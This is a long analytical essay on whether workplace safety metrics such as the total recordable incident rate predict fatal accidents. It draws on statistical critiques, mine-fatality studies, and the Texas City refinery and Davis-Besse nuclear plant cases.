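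A number that anyone can reproduce makes a decision easier to defend, even if it leaves out something important. If an official rejects a dam because she judges from experience that the valley is unsuitable, critics can question her experience. If she rejects it because its cost exceeds its benefit under a published rule, they have to attack the rule. Safety managers similarly have to defend their decisions to regulators, insurers and courts. A training record may persuade a judge more readily than an engineer's feeling that the crew knows the plant well, regardless of which better predicts accidents.

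Porter's account helps to explain why a company would choose a defensible number, but the company might then ignore it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell use the term policy–practice decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts a policy for show and doesn't follow it. Earlier research had concentrated on these cases, but they argue that growing demands for audits and accountability make this harder to get away with and encourage means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation faithfully carries out a practice with little or no known connection to its purpose.

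Suppose a company requires every supervisor to hold ten safety conversations a month. If the supervisors invent the conversations, this is policy–practice decoupling, and an auditor who interviews the workers may expose it. If they hold the conversations but accidents are unaffected, this is means–ends decoupling, and the auditor will find full compliance. Stricter auditing can therefore lead supervisors to hold real conversations that still don't prevent accidents. The company may even be worse off, because these conversations take up time that the false records did not.

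Drew Rae and David Provan applied a related distinction to safety departments in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). *Safety work* is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as holding meetings, completing risk assessments and investigating incidents. The *safety of work* is how well it actually protects people from harm. Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds:

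- *Social safety* expresses and reinforces the belief that people in the organisation care about safety.
- *Demonstrated safety* shows outsiders that the organisation is meeting its obligations.
- *Administrative safety* creates and follows the organisation's own rules and procedures.
- *Physical safety* changes the workplace or the way people do the job, for example by fitting a guard to a machine.

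Physical safety work can prevent harm most directly, while the other kinds may prevent it only indirectly or not at all. An organisation can keep doing these other kinds without evidence that they reduce accidents, because they also serve other purposes. For example, a contractor may need a safety management system to win contracts, whether or not the system protects its employees.

Safety work is easy to count because it leaves records. A company knows how many risk assessments its staff completed last year, but it has no record of the injuries that didn't happen. It can then use the number of assessments to justify hiring people to do more of them. A manager who proposes stopping the assessments will look as though she cares less about safety, and she will struggle to show that stopping is harmless because serious accidents are rare. The assessments can therefore continue for years.

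These three works are mainly historical and conceptual. They explain how safety activity could lose its connection to safety, but they don't estimate how much of that activity is useless. Some of it surely prevents harm, since an inspection done only to satisfy a regulator may still find a cracked pipe.

### Do organisations measure what matters least?

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard made a stronger claim in *How to Measure Anything* (2007). He argued that the variables organisations measure most are usually the ones whose measurement is least useful for their decisions, a pattern he called *measurement inversion*. The claim relies on a standard idea from decision theory, that information is valuable to a decision only if it might change that decision.

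A plant's managers might have to decide whether to spend £2 million on a pressure-relief system that would prevent an explosion costing £100 million. Their engineers think the chance of such an explosion during the system's life is either 1% or 5%, and that both are equally likely. The average is 3%, so the system would prevent £3 million of losses on average, and the managers should buy it for an expected gain of £1 million. If they could learn the true chance first, they would buy the system only if it was 5%, when the expected gain is £3 million. Their expected gain before learning the chance would therefore rise to £1.5 million, so the information is worth up to £500,000.

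The system would also prevent some minor injuries, a benefit worth between £20,000 and £60,000. Knowing the exact figure would not change the decision, because the plant should buy the system either way. Yet many plants could calculate that figure from their existing records, and might never have paid anyone to study the explosion.

Hubbard's evidence for the inversion came from business cases he analysed as a consultant, many of them for investments in computer systems. He calculated the value of measuring each uncertain quantity more precisely, and found that his clients had usually put most of their measurement effort into quantities where more precision had little or no value. This is suggestive, but companies that hire a consultant to analyse a difficult decision aren't typical, and the calculated values depend on models that Hubbard helped to build. The cases are also weak evidence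 about safety decisions. Manheim cites Hubbard for the milder point that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important, and does not test the inversion.

Some of the inversion would appear even in an organisation that measured sensibly, because the more carefully a company has measured something, the less it can gain by measuring it again. If further measurement of minor injuries has little value, that may only be because the company has already learned what it needed to know about them. The inversion is best treated as a plausible warning that organisations neglect some important quantities, though the evidence for how often they do is weak.

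Its practical lesson still holds despite this objection. *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a 2020 preprint by Manheim, draws on Hubbard's work to suggest that even a rough or biased measure of something nobody has measured can add more than refining the usual figures further. If a school's score depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science and art, and even a crude measure of those subjects would reduce that pressure. Similarly, a plant that reports its injury rate to two decimal places might learn more from one engineer's rough ranking of its ten worst pipes.

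### When convenience is a good enough reason

Manheim accepts that organisations should sometimes choose a metric because it is easy to measure, but he wants them to do so deliberately rather than by default. He recommends spending time on a metric in proportion to its importance, its likely effects and the chance that people will manipulate it. A monthly count of missing hard hats needs little analysis if the storeroom only uses it to order replacements, but much more if a regulator uses it to decide which building sites to leave uninspected.

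Ways of improving on a convenient metric also have drawbacks. Keeping the metric secret makes it harder to game, but it can reduce trust, and people will soon work out a metric that the company uses for regular feedback. Human reviewers can notice sloppy work that a count would miss, but reviewing takes time, and staff may try to flatter the reviewers. Adding more measures makes people less likely to neglect what the old measure left out, but it can leave them unsure what to concentrate on. It also achieves little if the same trick defeats all of the measures. For example, if a plant counts inspections, training sessions and safety meetings, a manager can raise all three numbers by signing off work that nobody did.

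Of these concerns, the causal link between a metric and its goal is especially easy to overlook. Manheim notices this even in the RAND framework for automated vehicles. The framework initially includes the principle that measures should have a causal connection with safety, based on the physics of driving, but its discussion of the validity of leading measures omits it. Cost and availability are harder to forget because they come up every time someone has to collect the data.

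Organisations can also take a metric that was chosen well for one purpose and use it for another. Schools in England use a short phonics check to identify young children who may struggle with reading, and research has found it useful for this. Manheim describes how the check quickly became a way to hold teachers and schools to account. The results were already available and easy to compare, so this second use took little extra work.

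## Do low counts of minor injuries mean a low risk of death?

A low count of minor injuries is weak evidence that a workplace has a low risk of death. At most workplaces the count depends heavily on chance, and the hazards that cause most minor injuries often differ from those that cause most deaths. Research on American mines has found that injuries help to predict deaths, but the link is small after adjusting for mine size.

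### What the injury rate counts

The injury measure American companies use most is the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), the number of recordable work injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a TRIR of 2 means roughly two cases per hundred workers a year. An injury is recordable if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. A company with three cases in 350,000 hours has a TRIR of 3 × 200,000 / 350,000, or 1.71.

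The definition comes from record-keeping rules under a federal law of 1970. Companies now use the rate to choose contractors, judge managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked. The rate gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it leaves out a falling girder that narrowly misses someone.

### How much chance can do

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, asked whether the rate is steady enough for these uses. They recommend reporting it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a rare event that has happened *N* times, their formula simplifies to:

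*N* + 1.92 ± 1.96√(*N* + 0.96)

Dividing the two results by the number of 200,000-hour blocks worked gives the interval for TRIR. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1, with an interval of 2.92 ± 2.74, or 0.18 to 5.66. The true rate could plausibly be a fifth of the reported figure or more than five times it.

The upper limit is sound, but the lower one is unreliable for such a small count. Hallowell and colleagues say their formula agrees with more exact methods to within 1%, but the standard exact interval for one event is 0.025 to 5.57, and its lower limit is only about a seventh of their 0.18. They also mistakenly treat 0.18 to 5.66 as the range of results the company should expect, which would make any result below 0.18 unusually low. If the true rate is 1, the company has a 37% chance (e^−1) of having no injuries in the next 200,000 hours, so a TRIR of zero would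 not be unusual.

The general warning about small counts still holds despite these errors. If the company has two injuries in its next 200,000 hours, its TRIR doubles from 1 to 2, and a manager may have to explain why. But two and one is the most even way to split three injuries between two equal periods, so the doubling is no evidence that anything changed.

Comparing two larger companies is harder. In the study's main example, Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and Company C has 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The intervals overlap, at 0.69 to 2.95 for B and 0.54 to 1.19 for C. Hallowell and colleagues say that C's distribution fits entirely within B's, although C's interval starts lower, and conclude that the two records are statistically indistinguishable.

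Comparing the rates directly is easy and is a better test than overlap. B worked 14% of the combined hours, so if the true rates were equal, each of the 31 injuries would have a 14% chance of being B's. B would then have 4.4 injuries on average, and seven or more about 13% of the time. Including results at least as unlikely in the other direction raises that probability to about 19%. The study's conclusion therefore holds for this pair, since the figures do not establish that C is safer. They also do not establish that the companies are equally safe, because B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about three-quarters of C's to four times it.

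With more data, the overlap rule would give the wrong answer. If both companies kept the same rates for three years, they would have 21 and 72 injuries. Their intervals would still overlap slightly (0.93 to 2.18 and 0.64 to 1.01), but a difference that large between their rates would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A client choosing between these companies could therefore learn something from three years of TRIR, but not from one.

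Reporting TRIR to decimal places is harder to justify. To estimate a TRIR of 1 to between 0.95 and 1.05, a company needs about 300 million hours of work, during which it would record about 1,500 injuries. That is a year's work for 150,000 people. For a second meaningful decimal place, it needs about 30 billion hours.

### The records of ten firms

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed real monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction firms. They fitted several statistical models to each firm's record and kept the one that fitted best. They checked it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. They then used simulations to estimate how much of the result was due to chance.

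They concluded that 96 to 98% of the variation in TRIR was random, that past TRIR predicted future TRIR reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and that TRIR had no discernible association with deaths. They therefore advised companies to stop using TRIR as a proxy for serious injuries and deaths, or for comparing contractors and teams.

Something is wrong with the reported size of the data. The original report gives the period as 17 years in its headline and 15 in its text, and the total as 3.26 trillion hours. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that total would require about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years, which is well over half the American workforce and nearly 11 million workers per firm. Over 17 years, it would still require about 96 million.

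The journal version, by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), gives the period as 15 years but still reports 3.26 trillion hours. Both versions refer readers to a 2020 doctoral thesis by Rico Salas, one of the researchers, for details of the method, so that is the place to check the figure. "Trillion" may be a mistake for "billion", which would give each firm a believable 11,000 or so workers, but this is only a guess.

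The findings from the firms' records depend on this figure, though the confidence intervals do not. With 3.26 trillion hours and a TRIR of 1, each firm would have had about 9,000 injuries a month, and chance would typically have changed that number by only about 1%. Each firm would have worked the 300 million hours needed for one decimal place in about five days. It would be very strange if such rates were almost entirely random. With 3.26 billion hours, each firm would have had about nine injuries a month, give or take three, and a large random component would not be surprising.

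Even with the smaller figure, "96 to 98% random" doesn't rule out stable differences between firms, because the models describe how each firm's rate moved over time. If one firm had a true TRIR of 0.5 in every month and another had a true TRIR of 3, all the movement within each firm would be chance and no model could predict it, but anyone could use last year's figures to predict which firm would have more injuries next year. Hallowell and colleagues also explain the percentage by saying that the best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2 to 4% of trials, but a forecast can miss the exact figure and still rank firms correctly.

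If 96% of the variation in a firm's TRIR is chance, its correlation with any other measure can't exceed √0.04 = 0.2 except by luck, even if the true risks of injury and death rise and fall together. The missing association between TRIR and deaths is therefore also weak evidence for Hallowell and colleagues' inference that recordable injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons".

Death counts are even noisier. Suppose the firms worked 3.26 billion hours and one worker in 10,000 died each year, roughly the rate in American construction. The 1,800 monthly records would then include about 160 deaths. If the true risk of death varied by half its average, and the risk of injury was perfectly correlated with it, the expected correlation between monthly TRIR and monthly deaths would be only about 0.03. The margin of error with 1,800 records is about 0.05 either way, so the researchers would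 probably not have detected the correlation. Their result would be strong evidence of separate causes if they really had trillions of hours, but it is not strong evidence with a believable number. Neither version gives the number of deaths or a margin of error for the association.

### Heinrich's triangle

Hallowell and colleagues say their result challenges an idea that has shaped safety work since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He drew on about 50,000 incidents and estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

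The triangle's defenders use it to support several claims. One is that the ratio is fixed, so a manager can estimate major injuries by counting minor ones. Another is that minor and major injuries have the same causes. If both claims are true, preventing minor injuries should prevent deaths in proportion. But the shape alone supports neither, because any set of accidents forms a triangle if the worse ones are rarer. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he sorted them.

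A fixed ratio is very unlikely, since even the ratio of serious crashes to airbag crashes differs between Waymo's cars and human drivers. But workplaces with more minor injuries could still tend to have more deaths later, and this weaker link would be enough to make TRIR useful. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research body, have tested for it in mines.

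### Injuries and deaths in American mines

American mines are a good place to test the claim because they must all report their hours, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. At least one miner died in 668 of the yearly records.

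*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and 413 fatal years. Both studies report odds ratios, which here give the factor by which each extra incident multiplies the odds of a death the following year. A value of 1 means no relationship.

| Incident in the previous year | Yorio and Moore, no adjustment | Yorio and Moore, adjusted for hours and the other incidents | Yorio and colleagues, adjusted for hours |
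|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13* |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01* | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01* | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

*\* Not statistically distinguishable from 1.*

Without any adjustment, every kind of incident predicts deaths, and disabling injuries predict them strongly. Much of this is due to mine size, because a mine with a thousand workers has more injuries than a mine with ten and more chances for someone to die. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for size, the two most common kinds of injury, which make up most of TRIR, no longer detectably predicted deaths.

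In the later study those two kinds of injury did predict deaths, while disabling injuries did not. Yorio and colleagues attribute the difference to the different years and mines, but the models also differ. The earlier model included all four kinds of incident together, while the later study tested them one at a time. Mines with many lost-day injuries also tend to have many other reportable injuries (the correlation is 0.66), so it is hard to tell how much each contributes when a model includes both. The two results for disabling injuries also differ less than they seem to, since their confidence intervals, 1.05 to 1.82 and 0.83 to 1.54, mostly overlap.

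Yorio and Moore also compared injury rates, which is closer to how companies use TRIR. In the year before a death, mines averaged 3.62 lost-day injuries per 200,000 hours, compared with 1.70 before a year without a death. The rates for other reportable injuries were 1.44 and 0.87. With disabling injuries included, the totals were about 5.1 and 2.6, so mines that went on to have a death had roughly twice the injury rate of those that didn't. This is the best evidence for TRIR, and it conflicts with the claim that injuries and deaths are unrelated.

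The severity of the injuries seems to matter as well. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no detectable increase. But Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several ways of dividing the data, which tends to make a pattern look stronger than it is.

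A real association can still be nearly useless for judging one mine. The figures in the later study imply about 180,000 yearly records and about a 0.23% chance of a fatal year at an average mine. Ten extra reportable injuries would multiply the odds by 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48, and raise that chance to 0.34%. A regulator with ten inspectors and thousands of mines might reasonably use that difference to decide which to inspect first. But nearly all the mines with ten extra injuries would have no death the next year, and many deaths would happen at mines with few injuries.

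### Studies that point the other way

In other industries, fewer reported injuries sometimes go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite construction research that linked pushing an already low injury count towards zero with a greater likelihood of deaths. They also cite research in commercial aviation that found fewer deaths where there were more incident reports, and a comparison of American states that found those with low rates of nonfatal injury tended to have high rates of fatal injury.

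Differences in reporting could explain much of this, because a count of minor injuries partly measures how willing people are to report them. Deaths are harder to hide than sprained wrists, so a workforce that fears blame will record few injuries for each death. An airline whose pilots report every small fault may look worse on paper than one whose pilots keep quiet, but be safer because it learns about faults early.

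In the mine data, reports of near misses rose by 67% in the year after a death. Conditions may have worsened, but it seems more likely that managers and miners became more alert and reported more.

The aviation results also depend on very few deaths. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, estimated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would fly for about 19,000 years, or seven million flights, before dying in a crash. At that rate, many airlines will have no fatal crash for years, and a single crash can change which of them looks dangerous. Any correlation between airlines' incident reports and their death rates is therefore fragile, whether positive or negative.

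### Which workplaces and which hazards

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies compare different things. Hallowell and colleagues followed changes within construction firms, the NIOSH researchers compared thousands of mines, and the study of states compared whole populations of workers under different reporting conditions.

The mines range from sand pits to underground coal mines. Suppose sand pits have TRIRs between 1 and 3 and one worker in 20,000 dies each year, while underground mines have TRIRs between 4 and 6 and one in 4,000 dies. Suppose also that TRIR is unrelated to deaths within each group. Across all the mines, a higher TRIR will still be associated with a higher death rate, because underground mines have higher rates of both injury and death. But an underground mine that cuts its TRIR from 6 to 4 will be just as deadly as before. The NIOSH models adjusted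 for hours but not for the type of mine, so some of the association they found may be due to differences between types of mine.

The type of hazard matters for a similar reason. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the causes of incidents at the mines in the 2000 to 2012 data. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths, and machinery caused 19%. Handling materials and using hand tools caused nearly half of all nonfatal injuries, but neither is among the ten leading causes of death. A mine that prevented all of those injuries with gloves and lifting equipment could nearly halve its injury rate while preventing fewer than 3% of its deaths.

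Near misses may predict deaths in mining because the regulator requires mines to report only dangerous ones. Roof falls made up 73% of the reported near misses, and a roof fall that hurts nobody could easily have killed someone standing a few metres away. We shouldn't expect the same result in an office that counts loose carpets as near misses.

Yorio and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that less severe incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only when both involve the same type of hazard. On this view, minor injuries from moving vehicles can warn of deaths from moving vehicles, but TRIR combines them with unrelated injuries such as cut fingers, which usually make up most of the total. The problem is worse for explosions, because the failures that lead to them may injure nobody until the explosion itself, as happened at the Texas City refinery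 in 2005.

### Validating one proxy against another

If TRIR is a poor guide to deaths, it is also a poor standard for judging other metrics. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies they used TRIR as the outcome measure, both to identify effective safety practices and to validate leading metrics as predictive. A company that replaces TRIR with one of those leading metrics may therefore still be relying on TRIR indirectly.

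Correlations do not reliably carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the number of safety audits has a correlation of 0.5 with low TRIR, and low TRIR has a correlation of 0.5 with few deaths. It is tempting to conclude that audits must go with fewer deaths. But if *a* and *b* are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere within:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here that is 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1, so sites with more audits could have more deaths. The known correlations guarantee a positive result only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If the two are equal, each must be above about 0.71. No study discussed here finds a link between TRIR and deaths nearly that strong.

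Random variation in TRIR can also lead researchers to discard a leading metric that does forecast injuries, because the metric may show little correlation with a TRIR based on a handful of cases.

Managers' reactions to injury rates also make the data harder to interpret. Yorio and colleagues describe a five-year study of one infrastructure project in which safety talks and audits predicted later injury rates, and injury rates predicted later talks and audits. If managers hold more talks after a bad month, and the next month is better only because the bad one was unlucky, the talks will appear to have worked.

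### Counting controls on deadly hazards

In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (2023), Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose measuring whether a site has protected its workers from the hazards most likely to kill them. An observer visits a crew, lists the high-energy hazards and checks whether each has a direct control. The high-energy control assessment (HECA) score is the share of those hazards that have one.

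A hazard is high-energy if it involves more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an 80 kg worker falling 1.9 metres. Earlier research by Hallowell and others found that contact with this much energy is most likely to cause a serious injury or death, while contact with less than 500 joules is most likely to cause an injury that needs only first aid. Few observers can calculate joules on a building site, so observers use 13 icons for common hazards such as suspended loads and moving vehicles.

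A direct control must target the hazard and, when properly installed and used, remove the energy or reduce the worker's exposure to below 1,500 joules. It must also work even if someone makes a mistake. A solid barrier between workers and traffic can qualify, but training and warning signs can't, because they depend on people paying attention.

In the article's example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards, including the suspended load, nearby power lines and passing vehicles. Five have direct controls, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. Insects and uneven ground don't count, though uneven ground might well cause the crew's next recordable injury.

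HECA improves on TRIR by concentrating on hazards that can kill and by yielding data from every visit, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A score from one visit with nine hazards is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 81%. A hundred similar visits would narrow the interval to about three percentage points either side of the score if the hazards were independent, but hazards at the same site usually aren't.

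The score also has weaknesses. If the observer overlooks one of the four uncontrolled hazards, the score rises from 5/9 to 5/8, so the less careful inspection makes the site look safer. Every high-energy hazard counts equally, whether a worker is near it for a minute or all day. The energy threshold can also exclude deadly hazards. A 2 kg wrench dropped from 20 metres lands with only about 390 joules, but it could kill someone it hits on the head.

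Oguz Erkal and Hallowell call HECA an initial attempt. They argue for it from the physics of injury and the logic of controls, but they do not present data showing that sites with low scores later had more deaths. Their argument is plausible, and it links HECA to death more directly than TRIR is linked, but it still needs that test. They also hope HECA will help explain how leading activities affect long-term injury rates. If companies judge training by whether it raises HECA scores before anyone has compared those scores with deaths, they will again be validating one proxy against another.

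## Why did indicators look good at a refinery and a nuclear plant that were failing?

The safety indicators at the Texas City refinery looked good because they mostly measured falls, cuts and other personal injuries, while the worst danger came from neglected equipment. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the regulator tracked leaks, but its limit was about forty times the size of the leak that was corroding the reactor's steel lid. People at both plants had seen signs of the danger, but those signs did not change the numbers their superiors relied on.

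### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when it held 158 feet. Relief valves opened and sent the hot liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed and the liquid ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

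Cost targets determined half of the site's bonus, and safety determined a tenth. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the bonus was the recordable injury rate. Managers' personal contracts covered deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). The refinery's process safety team tracked equipment inspections, relief-valve tests and unfinished corrective actions, but by 2004 none of these measures affected anyone's pay.

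The injury figures were very good. A study BP commissioned in 2002 called the site's personal safety excellent, and in July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. Hopkins notes that the rate was a third of the industry average. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever.

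Three workers had died at the site in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board reports that the injury rate excluded deaths, but including them would have added only three cases. BP increased the site's bonuses despite the deaths.

### Warnings that did not count

The 2002 study that praised personal safety also warned of a possible major accident. It found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, and many overdue inspections. A follow-up report blamed the refinery's condition on cuts to maintenance spending, which had fallen by 41% during the 1990s. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining that piping, but nobody had done it.

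The refinery also counted losses of containment, in which a substance escapes from the pipes or vessels that should hold it. There were 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52% in two years. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but according to the site's business plan for 2005, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

Managers' safety figures left out some of the most relevant events. The drum and stack that overflowed in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records.

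Employees were still worried about a catastrophe. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 of them in late 2004 said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". Eight days before the explosion, the site's health and safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

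The best evidence that the injury rate affected decisions comes from BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining, who told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. Better metrics might still not have changed the outcome, because BP's refining leaders already knew the site was in poor condition when they called for a 25% budget cut there in late 2004. The site's leader managed to get less than half of the cut reversed.

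OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a trade-press report, quotes a criticism of OSHA's national focus on inspecting sites with high injury rates. Inspectors following that policy were unlikely to visit a refinery whose rate was a third of the average.

### Hopkins's objection to the Baker report

At the Safety Board's request, BP set up an independent review led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to monitor process safety at its American refineries. BP had already acknowledged, after three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, that injury figures could give "a false sense of security".

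In 2003, BP's central safety staff told a committee of the company's board that they would monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment, but their annual report to the committee the next year included neither figure. Managers also combined data from several refineries as they passed it upwards, which made it harder for executives to see that one site was getting worse.

The Baker Panel criticised BP for relying on lagging metrics instead of leading ones. Hopkins argues that this confuses the distinction between leading and lagging metrics with the distinction between process safety and *personal safety*, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents. In his view, the count of days away from work was a poor guide to explosions because it measured personal safety, and a leading metric of personal safety would have been no better. He points out that the panel's own main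 proposal for a new metric, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, was a lagging one.

Figures from Texas City support him:

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Observations of workers' behaviour: 48,000 in 2004 | Recordable injury rate: "best ever" in July 2004 |
| Process safety | Overdue inspections: 2,105 in 2002, 1,788 in 2004 | Losses of containment: 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 |

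A manager who switched from the injury rate to the behaviour observations would have replaced a lagging metric with a leading one but learned nothing about the state of the pipes. By the panel's definition, the losses of containment were a lagging metric, yet they gave the clearest numerical warning. According to Hopkins, nobody at an airline would judge the risk of a crash by how often staff are off work with injuries. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which he had studied earlier, had an impeccable injury record before it exploded.

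However, the table shows that measuring process safety would not have been enough. Overdue inspections at Texas City, which totaled 8,050 in 2000, fell between 2002 and 2004, so a manager watching this leading metric might have felt reassured as leaks increased. The figures are unreliable because the site had no data for some types of equipment in the earlier years and did not track whole piping systems. BP's data for its Cherry Point refinery showed almost no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2005, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several vessels overdue for inspection and many overdue piping inspections.

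Hopkins agrees with the panel that pay should depend partly on process safety, despite his concerns about gaming. He thinks bonuses work partly as praise, which would explain why a safety measure worth only a tenth of the bonus seems to have had so much influence. Texas City offers some evidence that pay also affects process safety figures. The site's closure rate for process safety actions fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. This suggests the bonus had kept the closure rate up, but it does not show that closing the actions had made the refinery safer.

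### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, came close to a serious accident in 2002. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains how. Pressurised water containing boric acid cools the reactor, which sits in a steel vessel under a lid six inches thick. Three of the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the lid, cracked and leaked acidic water onto the steel.

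Leaking coolant usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of acid, which do not corrode the metal. Under some conditions the acid stays liquid, and an industry study had found that it could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. When workers inspected the lid in March 2002, they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained beneath it, and the lining had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

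The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though it stressed that the estimate was uncertain.

### Why the ratings stayed green

From April 2000 the NRC rated plants green, white, yellow or red, with green the best. It based the ratings on its inspectors' findings and on figures the plants reported, including how much coolant they leaked. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole. The NRC had also considered Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer under the previous system.

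The NRC allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its nozzles, but a plant's overall leak rate does not show where the water comes from. The NRC limited leaks of unknown origin to one gallon a minute. Davis-Besse had normally leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In 1998 the rate rose to as much as 0.8, largely because of a faulty valve, which masked the leak at the lid. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level. The NRC did not pursue the difference because the rate was still far below the limit.

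FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit but about 13,000 gallons a year. Comparing the plant's average measured leakage over several months with its own past would have shown that something had changed, though not where the leak was. Other leaks probably contributed to the rise. Lowering the limit to 0.025 gallons a minute would not have worked, because the measurements were so imprecise that some daily estimates were negative.

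There were other signs that something was wrong:

- Staff had seldom needed to clean boric acid from the air coolers in the reactor building, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted about a month, clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. They also collected rust particles.
- Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown them to an NRC inspector, who did not remember them and said they would not have worried him at the time.

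The inspectors knew about much of this, but they had not learned that such signs could mean a corroding lid. They also believed that FirstEnergy was dealing with the causes, but the company had instead made cleaning the coolers routine. An inspection report in 1999 described the clogged filters as a distraction to plant staff. Because nobody considered the signs important, they did not reach specialists who might have recognised them. The rating system introduced in 2000 made this worse by limiting inspection reports to problems of more than minor significance, which excluded a leak below the limit.

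Davis-Besse's good rating also made the NRC less likely to discover that the plant no longer deserved it, because the NRC gave good performers fewer inspections and spent less time discussing them. Staff shortages added to the problem. The post of senior project engineer for the plant was vacant for much of 1997 to 2000, and inspectors could follow up only a few of the several thousand problem reports that a plant typically produces each year.

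Evidence from another plant finally led to the discovery. In 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around its nozzles. The NRC and the industry then ranked 69 reactors by how closely they resembled Oconee in operating time and temperature, both of which promote cracking. Davis-Besse ranked among the most vulnerable while its rating was still green. The NRC asked for an inspection by the end of 2001, FirstEnergy negotiated a delay until February 2002, and the inspection revealed the hole. Nobody had predicted the hole, but the ranking gave the NRC a specific physical reason to inspect the lid.

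GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to spot early signs that a plant owner's approach to safety is getting worse. The NRC refused, saying that this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO replied that the NRC could analyse such information without telling owners how to run their plants. The NRC's caution is understandable, but its existing indicators had not detected four years of corrosion.

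### What replaced the old refinery indicators

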